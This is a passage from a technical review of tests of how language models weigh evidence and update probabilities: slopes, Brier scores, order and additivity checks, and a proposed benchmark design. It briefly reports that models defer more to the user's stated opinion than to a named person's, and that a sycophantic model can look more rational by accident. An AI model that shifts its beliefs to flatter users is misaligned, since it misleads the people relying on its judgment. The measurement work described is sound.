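| 97.6% | 40 to 1 | 16 decibans | 1.6 | Underreaction |

Every model had a slope below 1. The open-weight model Qwen3-30B had the lowest, 0.13, when it answered without reasoning, so its updates were about eight times too large. When it moved from 50 to 91 percent, the outcomes would have justified a move to about 57 percent. The highest slope, 0.89, belonged to a version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained to state accurate probabilities, and it was the only model whose interval included 1. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had slopes between these two values.

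These slopes probably exaggerate the overreaction. The researchers sampled each probability only once, and a model that gives 60 percent on one try might give 70 on the next. These random differences count as updates but are unrelated to the truth, so they pull the slope towards zero. Averaging several samples at each step would reduce this effect.

The slope also leaves out every update in which the model repeated the same probability, which was 68 percent of updates for the best-scoring model. Some of these repeats must have been correct, since many of the results were irrelevant controls. But if a model didn't change its probability after a decisive result, that update would be left out too, so a slope near 1 shows only that the changes a model does make are about the right size.

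The slope compares cases with similar starting beliefs, so it doesn't penalize a model for an unusual prior. This matters for EDB-Bio, where half of the hypotheses are true by design. Only about 9 percent of measurements in the drug data it draws on show a significant effect, so a model with realistic expectations would start too low for this test. Starting too low does hurt the final probabilities, as the Brier score shows. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), so lower is better, and a constant answer of 50 percent gets 0.25. Claude Opus 5 got 0.277 and GPT-5.6 Sol got 0.288, both worse than that constant answer. Both models still ranked true hypotheses above false ones much better than chance, so their probabilities were informative but poorly calibrated. Telling models to start from 50 percent modestly improved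 their calibration but worsened their ranking.

Testers could use outcomes to judge a model's updates on collections of real evidence such as DRUID, which do not specify how strongly each passage should count. They would record how far each passage moved the model towards an answer, then check how often movements of each size were towards a correct answer. This would not require a likelihood ratio for each passage. The method needs many items because it judges averages, and its passages must be right about as often as they are in real use. If every conflicting passage in a test is false, the passage's answer is never correct, however far the model moves, so there is no meaningful slope to calculate.

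### Order and additivity

The order of two independent results shouldn't affect the conclusion, and together they should change a belief by the sum of their separate effects, measured in decibans. Testers can check both properties without knowing whether the hypothesis is true. Igoe and colleagues placed one persuasive result at four positions among ten and compared the model's belief when that result came first with its average belief across the three later positions. To test additivity, they paired a result that supported the hypothesis with a copy that reversed the effect. If the first result alone moves a model's belief by 6 decibans and the second alone by −6, the two together should leave it unchanged.

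| Model | Brier score | Effect of coming first | Departure from additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | −0.03 decibans | 0.26 decibans |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | −0.27 | 1.55 |
| Qwen3-30B, no reasoning | 0.334 | +0.69 | 7.54 |
| Qwen3-30B trained to state probabilities, no reasoning | 0.193 | +0.18 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3-30B trained as a classifier | 0.177 | +1.01 | 4.16 |
| Always answers 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

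The order effects are small. The largest, about 1 deciban, would change a probability of 50 percent to 56 percent. The failures of additivity are more serious. Qwen3's error was 7.54 decibans, which means its odds were off by a factor of nearly 6. Claude Opus 5's odds were off by a factor of about 1.4, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by a factor of 1.06. Reasoning before answering cut Qwen3's error to 2.87 decibans.

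Adding the changes is correct only if the two results are independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. That is doubtful here, because the reversed copy describes the same experiment with the opposite outcome. A biologist who saw both would suspect a mistake in one of them and might discount both. If the two single changes are equal and opposite, discounting them equally still gives a sum of zero, so a lack of independence can't justify a large error in those cases. The same objection would apply to a conflict test that used one passage and a contradictory rewrite of it.

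### Coherence with the model's own likelihoods

When no outside yardstick exists, a tester can ask the model how strong it thinks the evidence is. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, did this for predictions about how conversations would end and for judgments of what is moral or culturally acceptable. The model gives four probabilities, in separate questions. One is its prior probability for an outcome X, and another is its probability for X after learning the evidence E. The other two are the probability of seeing E if X is true and if X is false. Bayes' rule turns the prior and the last two into an implied answer:

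implied P(X | E) = P(E | X) × P(X) / [P(E | X) × P(X) + P(E | not X) × P(not X)]

Suppose a model gives a negotiation a 40 percent chance of ending in a deal. It estimates that the buyer would ask about delivery in 60 percent of talks that succeed and 20 percent of talks that fail. If the buyer asks, the model's own figures imply a 67 percent chance of a deal. If the model gives 80 percent, its error is 13 points. This way of measuring error works even for moral questions, which have no agreed answer.

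The models of that time made large errors. The typical (root-mean-square) error was about 20 points for GPT-4o mini, 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45 for Mistral 7B. The errors also depended on how the question was phrased. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini how many times out of ten it would call the outcome true, instead of asking for a percentage, its error rose to 42 points.

BASIL also tests how much a user's opinion changes the answer. The prompt either contains no opinion, says that a named person believes X will happen, or says that the user believes it. All six models in this comparison raised their probability of X more when the user believed it than when the named person did. This separates deference to the user from the information that anyone's opinion carries, provided the model has no reason to think the user is better informed than the named person.

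The average effect on error was often close to zero, but only because two opposite effects canceled out. For GPT-4o mini, the user's opinion increased the error by 0.097 where it raised an estimate that was already too high, and reduced the error by 0.104 where the estimate had been too low. The increase follows from arithmetic, since raising an estimate that is already above the target moves it further away. Still, the split shows how a sycophantic model could seem more rational by accident. Another weakness of the measure is that its implied answer accounts for E but not for the opinion, so it counts any response to the opinion as a departure from Bayes' rule, even if the user knows something relevant.

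In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) took the likelihoods from token probabilities. In one of their examples, the model completes "My favourite author is" with Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, before and after the sentence "I prefer reading social observers." To get the expected update, they divided the probability the model gave that sentence after a mention of Austen by its probability after a mention of Shakespeare, and took the logarithm. The observed update is the change in the log-odds of Austen against Shakespeare. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between expected and observed updates over 6,460 such comparisons.

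In ten pre-trained models with up to about 15 billion parameters, the coefficient ranged from 0.48 to 0.74 and generally rose with model size. But the coefficient is a correlation, so it would be 1 even if every observed update were a third of the expected one. The slope of observed against expected updates was only 0.30 to 0.48, so even the most coherent models moved less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied. Imran and colleagues couldn't fully explain this, but they found lower slopes when the evidence sentences were less probable. Noise in the likelihoods would also lower the slope, as noise in the updates does in EDB-Bio.

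A slope below 1 has opposite meanings in these two studies. Igoe and colleagues compare the warranted change with the model's change, so a slope of 0.4 means that the model's updates are 2.5 times as large as warranted. Imran and colleagues compare the model's change with the expected one, so the same slope means that the updates are 60 percent too small.

The results need not conflict, because they measure the model's change against different standards. Suppose a model's likelihoods make a passage 100 times as probable if the passage's answer is true than if it is false, but the passage changes the model's odds only tenfold, and outcomes show that a threefold change was justified. On a logarithmic scale, the model moved half as far as its own likelihoods implied and about twice as far as outcomes justified. The first comparison would give a slope of 0.5 and the second a slope of 0.48. Nobody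 has yet run both tests on the same model, so this explanation remains only a possibility.

### Coherent but wrong

Atwell and colleagues note that their test doesn't require a model to be calibrated, because it measures how the model's beliefs fit together. The test can therefore be used on disputed questions, but a model with poor judgment can pass it. Suppose a model gives Ridley Scott a 1 percent chance of having directed *The Dark Knight*, and judges that an unsourced sentence saying he did is 10,000 times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. After reading that sentence, the model should raise its estimate to 99 percent. If it does, the test records zero error, even though the model was wrong to use a figure of 10,000 for a sentence that anyone could have typed.

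A stubborn model can pass just as easily. If it rates the film's official credits as equally likely whoever the director was, then by its own figures the credits shouldn't change its estimate, and it gets a perfect score for staying at 1 percent. Similarly, the constant forecaster in the EDB-Bio comparison shows no order effect and no failure of additivity because it never responds to anything. Coherence scores therefore can't identify gullible and stubborn models without some outside check on the likelihoods.

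Calibration has a similar problem. A model that always answers 50 percent is perfectly calibrated on a test where half of the hypotheses are true, but its answers don't distinguish true hypotheses from false ones. The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes this. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.25, while a model that assigns high probabilities to true hypotheses and low probabilities to false ones can score well below that.

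Real models can also have one of the two properties without the other. GPT-5.6 Sol was the most additive model that Igoe and colleagues tested, but its forecasts scored worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent. The classifier had the best forecasts, but it also had the largest order effect and was by far the least additive of the trained models. Its updates were also too large, with a slope of 0.41.

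Even calibration doesn't guarantee good judgment on a new subject. When the researchers trained the classifier on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, it kept 58 to 86 percent of its improvement in calibration but almost none of its improvement in separating true hypotheses from false ones. It had probably learned that about half of the hypotheses were true, which held in all three areas.

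Coherence is still worth measuring because it helps locate faults. If a model rates a source as unreliable but follows it anyway, its updating is at fault, and training on consistency may help. Atwell and colleagues trained a small Llama model towards the answers that its own figures implied, which reduced both its error and the extra influence of the user's opinion. If a model follows a bad source because it rates the source highly, its updating may be sound, in which case it needs better information about which sources are usually right.

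## A worked design for a test of proportional updating

Coherence scores lack an outside check. A test can provide one by asking questions with a fixed list of options and telling the model how often a source is right. The design below is a proposal that combines existing methods. It has no results yet, although a closely related test exists for small models.

### Four factors and an uninformative source

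The design crosses four factors:

- **Strength of the model's belief:** the model gives its leading answer a probability of about 90 percent on some questions and about 40 percent on others.
- **Strength of the evidence:** the source is right 10, 60, 80 or 95 percent of the time.
- **Memory:** the model's leading answer is right or wrong.
- **Direction:** the passage supports that answer or opposes it.

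This makes 32 combinations. On a ten-option question, a source that is right 10 percent of the time does no better than a random guess, so its likelihood ratio is 1. Its answer should change nothing, and any movement it causes is a response to merely being told something.

A balanced mixture of evidence is a poor substitute for a source that guesses at random, which warrants no change in belief. *AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes one trial in which GPT-4o gave a probability of 0.96 to the hypothesis that health strongly predicts lifespan, then 0.51 after reading 25 facts for it and 25 against. The paper treats this drop as a failure to keep a strong prior belief. But if health were a strong predictor, a reader would expect most of the facts to support the hypothesis, so an even split is some evidence against it.

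The combinations won't come up equally often. Suppose a model knows 60 percent of the answers, the source is right 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent and fall evenly on the wrong options. In 1,000 questions, the tester can expect these numbers:

| | Passage supports memory | Passage opposes memory |
|---|---|---|
| Memory right | 480 | 120 |
| Memory wrong | 9 | 391 |

A source rarely repeats the model's mistake, so the tester will have to create extra items for the bottom-left cell. These don't distort the main score, because the tester presents each item separately and the warranted change depends on the prompt's description of the source. But the tester must give the items in that cell less weight when calculating accuracy, so that the "80 percent" source is still right 80 percent of the time.

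### Slope and intercept

In the ten-option example, the model starts with option A at 90 percent and option B at 2 percent, and the source names B. Sources that are right 60, 80 and 95 percent of the time have likelihood ratios of 13.5, 36 and 171, whose natural logarithms are 2.60, 3.58 and 5.14. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, so the log-odds of B against A should rise by the logarithm of that ratio, whatever the starting odds.

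The tester plots the measured changes against the warranted ones and fits a line:

change in log-odds = intercept + slope × ln(likelihood ratio)

| Model | Source right 10% | 60% | 80% | 95% | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal updater | 0 | 2.60 | 3.58 | 5.14 | 1 | 0 |
| Moves half as far | 0 | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.57 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Adds a fixed amount of trust | 1.50 | 4.10 | 5.08 | 6.64 | 1 | 1.5 |
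| Refuses blindly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies blindly, ending at 99 to 1 for B | 8.40 | 8.40 | 8.40 | 8.40 | 0 | 8.4 |

A tester needs both the slope and the intercept. The slope alone can't distinguish blind refusal from blind copying, because it is 0 for both, and the intercept alone can't distinguish blind refusal from ideal updating, because it is 0 for both of those.

A model that moves half as far ends with odds of about 0.3 to 1 for B even with the best source, so it would look like a blind refuser if judged only by its answers.

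Here the warranted change is on the horizontal axis, so a slope below 1 means the model updates too little, the reverse of what it means in EDB-Bio. Because the tester sets the warranted changes, random noise in the model's probabilities makes the slope less certain but doesn't pull it towards zero the way it does in EDB-Bio.

### Separating trust in the passage from distrust of memory

For an ideal updater, the change in log-odds doesn't depend on the starting belief. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) found that the change did depend on the starting belief in the models they tested. When they showed nine models a proposed answer to an arithmetic problem, the models carried only 0.20 to 0.65 of their starting log-odds into the final answer, whereas an ideal updater would have carried over the full value.

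A weight of 0.4 on memory moves the starting log-odds of B against A from −3.81 to −1.52. This gain of 2.28 for B comes before the source's reliability is taken into account, but a tester who used only opposing passages would mistake it for trust in the passage. Supporting passages distinguish the two effects because, when the source names A, trust in the passage raises A's lead over B, while discounting memory lowers it.

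The tester can estimate the discount by adding a term to the line:

change = intercept + slope × ln(likelihood ratio) + *c* × starting log-odds

The log-odds here are for the answer given in the passage. An ideal updater has *c* = 0. An updater that gives its starting belief a weight of 0.4 has *c* = −0.6, and a blind copier that always ends at the same confidence has *c* = −1.

Not every study finds this discount. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, added a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)" to multiple-choice questions. On average, the hint raised the log-odds of X by about the same amount whether X's starting probability was 10 or 90 percent. They sampled final answers after the models had reasoned freely, whereas Kawada and Kellis read the probabilities of prescribed answers to sums. This difference in method may explain why the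 results differ, but the disagreement is a good reason to vary belief strength instead of assuming that it doesn't matter.

### How a shared error breaks the yardstick

In the ten-option example, the ratio of 36 for the 80 percent source falls to 8 if B is a common misconception that accounts for half of its mistakes. Kawada and Kellis give the general formula:

ln(likelihood ratio) = ln(*r* / (1 − *r*)) − ln(*s*)

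Here *r* is the source's accuracy and *s* is the share of its mistakes that would fall on B if A were right. If the mistakes are spread evenly, *s* is 1/9 and the result is 1.39 + 2.20 = 3.58. If half of them fall on B, *s* is 1/2 and the result is 1.39 + 0.69 = 2.08.

If all four sources share this fault, each ratio is 4.5 times too high. A perfect updater who knew about the misconception would still get a slope of 1, but its intercept would be −1.5, and the tester would call it stubborn. The previously uninformative answer from the 10 percent source would now count against B, because under these assumptions that source names B more often when B is wrong than when B is right.

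The slope would also be distorted if the fault affected some sources more than others. For example, a good reference work might make few mistakes, most of them popular misconceptions, while weaker sources err at random. If only the 95 percent source had the fault, a perfect updater's slope across the four sources would be 0.75.

The remedy is to tell the model how wrong answers are distributed and then generate them from that distribution. In Guo and colleagues' prompt, a wrong predictor "chooses uniformly among the three incorrect options". If a tester uses this wording but always picks the most tempting wrong option, the prompt is false. Kawada and Kellis found that models adopt a wrong answer more readily when they already lean towards it, so tempting options raise adoption for a second reason.

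### The closest existing test

Guo and colleagues ran most of the scoring part of this design on Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, two open models small enough to sample hundreds of times per question. They used four-option questions and nine stated accuracies for the source, from 0 to 100 percent. With four options, the warranted change is ln(3*r* / (1 − *r*)), which is 0 for a source that is right 25 percent of the time. The table shows average changes in the log-odds of the answer the source gave.

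| Stated accuracy | Warranted change | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |

A line through these points has slope 0.06 and intercept 1.6 for Gemma, and slope 0.25 and intercept 2.8 for Qwen. Qwen's change at 95 percent is almost exactly right, so it would have received a perfect score on a test with only that source. But with a source no better than chance, Qwen's rate of choosing the source's answer still rose from 49 to 85 percent.

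Both models moved towards the source's answer even when the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 0 percent. They could treat a statement as evidence against an answer, because they moved away from X when told that a professor thought the answer was *not* X. But they apparently did not treat a low accuracy figure as a reason to doubt the source's answer.

Models of this size are far from the frontier. The frontier models that Shapira and colleagues tested followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose from 20 to 90 percent, but the experiment counted adopted answers, and a slope can't be calculated from those counts.

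### Measuring the probabilities

The tester can ask the model to write down a probability for each option, or ask the question many times and count the answers. Written probabilities take little compute but are coarse. In Igoe and colleagues' study, every model that wrote its probabilities as text used fewer than 100 distinct values in about 13,000 answers.

Models' probability estimates also cluster at the ends of the scale. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked models how probable a hypothesis was with and without one additional sentence, in separate conversations. If a model starts at 100 percent, a sentence that strengthens the hypothesis can't raise the estimate. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced the share of extreme answers in all 15 model configurations, by 6.5 to 39 percentage points. But in some configurations the average movement in the right direction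 also shrank, by up to 13.7 points, so the tester should compare both formats in a pilot.

Counting answers has the opposite weakness. An option with a probability of 2 percent will appear about four times in 200 samples, so the estimate for any one question is very rough. An option that never appears would have infinite negative log-odds. Guo and colleagues dealt with this by adding half a count to each side:

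log-odds = ln[(*k* + ½) / (*n* − *k* + ½)]

Here *k* is the number of times the option appears in *n* samples. With 200 samples, the result always stays between −6 and 6, and changes near either limit look smaller than they are. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) instead raised any stated probability below one in a million to one in a million. Either rule can affect the slope, so the tester should recalculate the slope with a different cutoff and report how many answers reached the limit.

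The tester should avoid the limits where possible. If A starts at 90 percent and the 95 percent source also names A, the warranted probability of A is 99.94 percent. Few models will write that figure, and no reasonable number of samples can confirm it. If A starts at 40 percent, the warranted probability is 99.1 percent. The tester should therefore pair strong supporting sources mainly with weak beliefs, and fit the line without the strong-belief items that fall outside the measurable range.

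The starting belief needs two independent measurements. If one noisy estimate serves as both the starting log-odds and the baseline for the change, an estimate that is too low by chance makes the change too high, and the model will appear to discount its memory. Using half of the baseline samples for each purpose removes the shared noise. Guo and colleagues split their samples for a similar reason when they compared responses to different sources.

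### Wordings and held-out kinds of evidence

Every reliability level should appear in several wordings. Shapira and colleagues used three, including "correct 90% of the time" and "has a 90% accuracy rate". Du and colleagues wrote ten templates for each of their 19 ways of expressing a claim. Some templates should stay unused until the final test so that developers can't tune a model to them.

The question needs equally careful wording, because the wording can change how much a model updates. In one comparison by Li and colleagues, a model read a stated rate for a coin and then saw new tosses. When the question asked for the rate in one form, the answer stayed the same regardless of the number of new tosses. When it asked in another form with the same correct answer, the model gave the stated rate as much weight as 54 tosses.

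Other variations do change the evidence. Jhang introduced the same sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that", and 13 of the 15 configurations moved less for the second. The direction is sensible because hearsay deserves less weight. But Jhang's dataset labels only whether a sentence strengthens or weakens the hypothesis, so the result can't show whether the reduction was the right size.

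A test should also hold out whole kinds of evidence, such as a source's past record instead of a percentage. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) gives exact targets for sources of uncertain reliability on two-option questions. Suppose a source has been right in 8 of 10 past cases and the reader began with no view of its accuracy. The formula gives these likelihood ratios:

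| Evidence for the same answer | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| One report | 3 |
| The same report, copied | 3 |
| Two separate observations by the same source | 7.5 |
| One report from each of two independent sources with this record | 9 |

Two observations from one source are weaker evidence than two from independent sources because both depend on that one source's uncertain reliability. A model that only counts agreeing passages would treat the last three rows alike.

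A model that updates well on one kind of evidence may not do so on another. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) tested 14 language models on cases that broke a pattern they had seen. After three such cases, the models made only 9 to 43 percent of the change that Bayes' rule called for. In Guo and colleagues' test, by contrast, Qwen updated too much for nearly every source. A single slope that pooled the two kinds of evidence could hide both errors.

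### What to report beside the slope

The slope measures changes, so a model with badly wrong starting beliefs can still get a perfect 1. The tester should therefore also report accuracy for each combination of right or wrong memory and supporting or opposing passage, and a Brier score for the final probabilities. The tester should also report the share of replies that mention a conflict to the user, since a model can update correctly without mentioning the conflict.

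It helps to report the average change at each reliability level, as Guo and colleagues do, along with an interval for each slope and intercept. If a model doesn't update at all on sources below 90 percent reliability and updates fully on the rest, its response isn't linear, but the slope alone wouldn't show this.

### Is a stated reliability too artificial?

Web pages don't come with an accuracy figure, so a model might handle such figures badly and still judge real sources well. Results from Gemma give this objection some support. A professor's answer moved Gemma 1.34 log-odds units further than a dog's did, while raising a predictor's stated accuracy from 5 to 95 percent moved it only 0.40 further. A test that used only the percentages would make Gemma seem almost insensitive to differences between sources, even though it does respond to them.

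Track records and descriptions such as "a standard textbook" are closer to what a model encounters in use, and they should have their own slopes. A description has no exact likelihood ratio, but the tester can ask the model, in a separate conversation, how often such a source is right. If the model estimates 95 percent for textbooks and 60 percent for forum posts but updates by the same amount for both, its updating is inconsistent with its own estimates, whether or not those are accurate.

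### Will models just compute the formula?

A prompt that states a source's accuracy and the number of options looks like an exercise in probability. Filbry and colleagues gave models invented protein classes and supplied every probability. Without reasoning, models generally violated Bayes' rule, but modern reasoning models calculated the correct answer exactly. A modern reasoning model could therefore get a slope of 1 in the proposed test, yet never do the calculation when reading a search result.

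Kawada and Kellis provide evidence that a model can make a correct judgment and then not use it. On logic problems, the models they tested rejected invalid answers when asked to check them, but adopted 93 to 100 percent of those rejected answers when they were offered as suggestions.

A model may update proportionally when it calculates but not otherwise. The tester can measure this gap by running the test with and without reasoning, and by comparing the slope for stated percentages with the slopes for evidence that is normally weighed without calculation. A model with a slope of 1.0 for percentages and 0.3 for other evidence can calculate a proportional update but doesn't apply that skill to the other evidence.

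Researchers with access to a model's internal states can also test what its answers depend on. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights after seeing which ones a user chose before. A model trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for a model trained on the users' true choices. The researchers could read an estimate of the user's preferences from the first model's internal states, and altering that estimate partly changed its recommendations, so its behavior depended to some extent on something like a belief. The same method could show whether a model that passes the percentage test uses an estimate of reliability when it reads ordinary text.

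### What if real evidence has no agreed ratio?

Nobody can say whether a particular news article is 5 or 50 times more probable if its claim is true than if it is false. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that asking a language model directly for the logarithm of this ratio gave inflated weights that often pointed in the wrong direction. It got better results by asking for two scores out of ten, one for how typical the text would be if the event were going to happen and one for how typical it would be if not, then adding 0.5 to each score and taking the logarithm of their ratio. This method can't produce a ratio above 21, so it would understate very strong evidence.

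Experts could supply the two scores instead, but they may not agree on numbers. Jhang cites a pilot study in which people struggled to agree on probabilities. The researchers then asked them to compare two cases and choose one. For conflict tests, experts could read two passages and say which should change a reader's mind more. Their answers would rank the passages, which is enough to test whether a model gives more weight to better evidence, but not whether it gives the right amount.

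Igoe and colleagues used an expert ranking of this kind in EDB-Bio, where biologists ordered types of evidence by their relevance to a hypothesis. Even the model that agreed best with the ranking had rank correlations of only 0.18 to 0.37, depending on the area of biology. In the drug experiments, every model underweighted results from other drugs with the same mechanism, relative to the experts' ranking.

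The experts could also be wrong, and relevance is only one part of the strength of evidence, since a highly relevant experiment can have an inconclusive result. If the truth later becomes known, a tester can check the ranking by comparing how much each type of evidence improves predictions. Otherwise, the tester can use only pairs of passages that nearly all the experts ranked in the same order, and count how often the model updates more on the passage they ranked higher.
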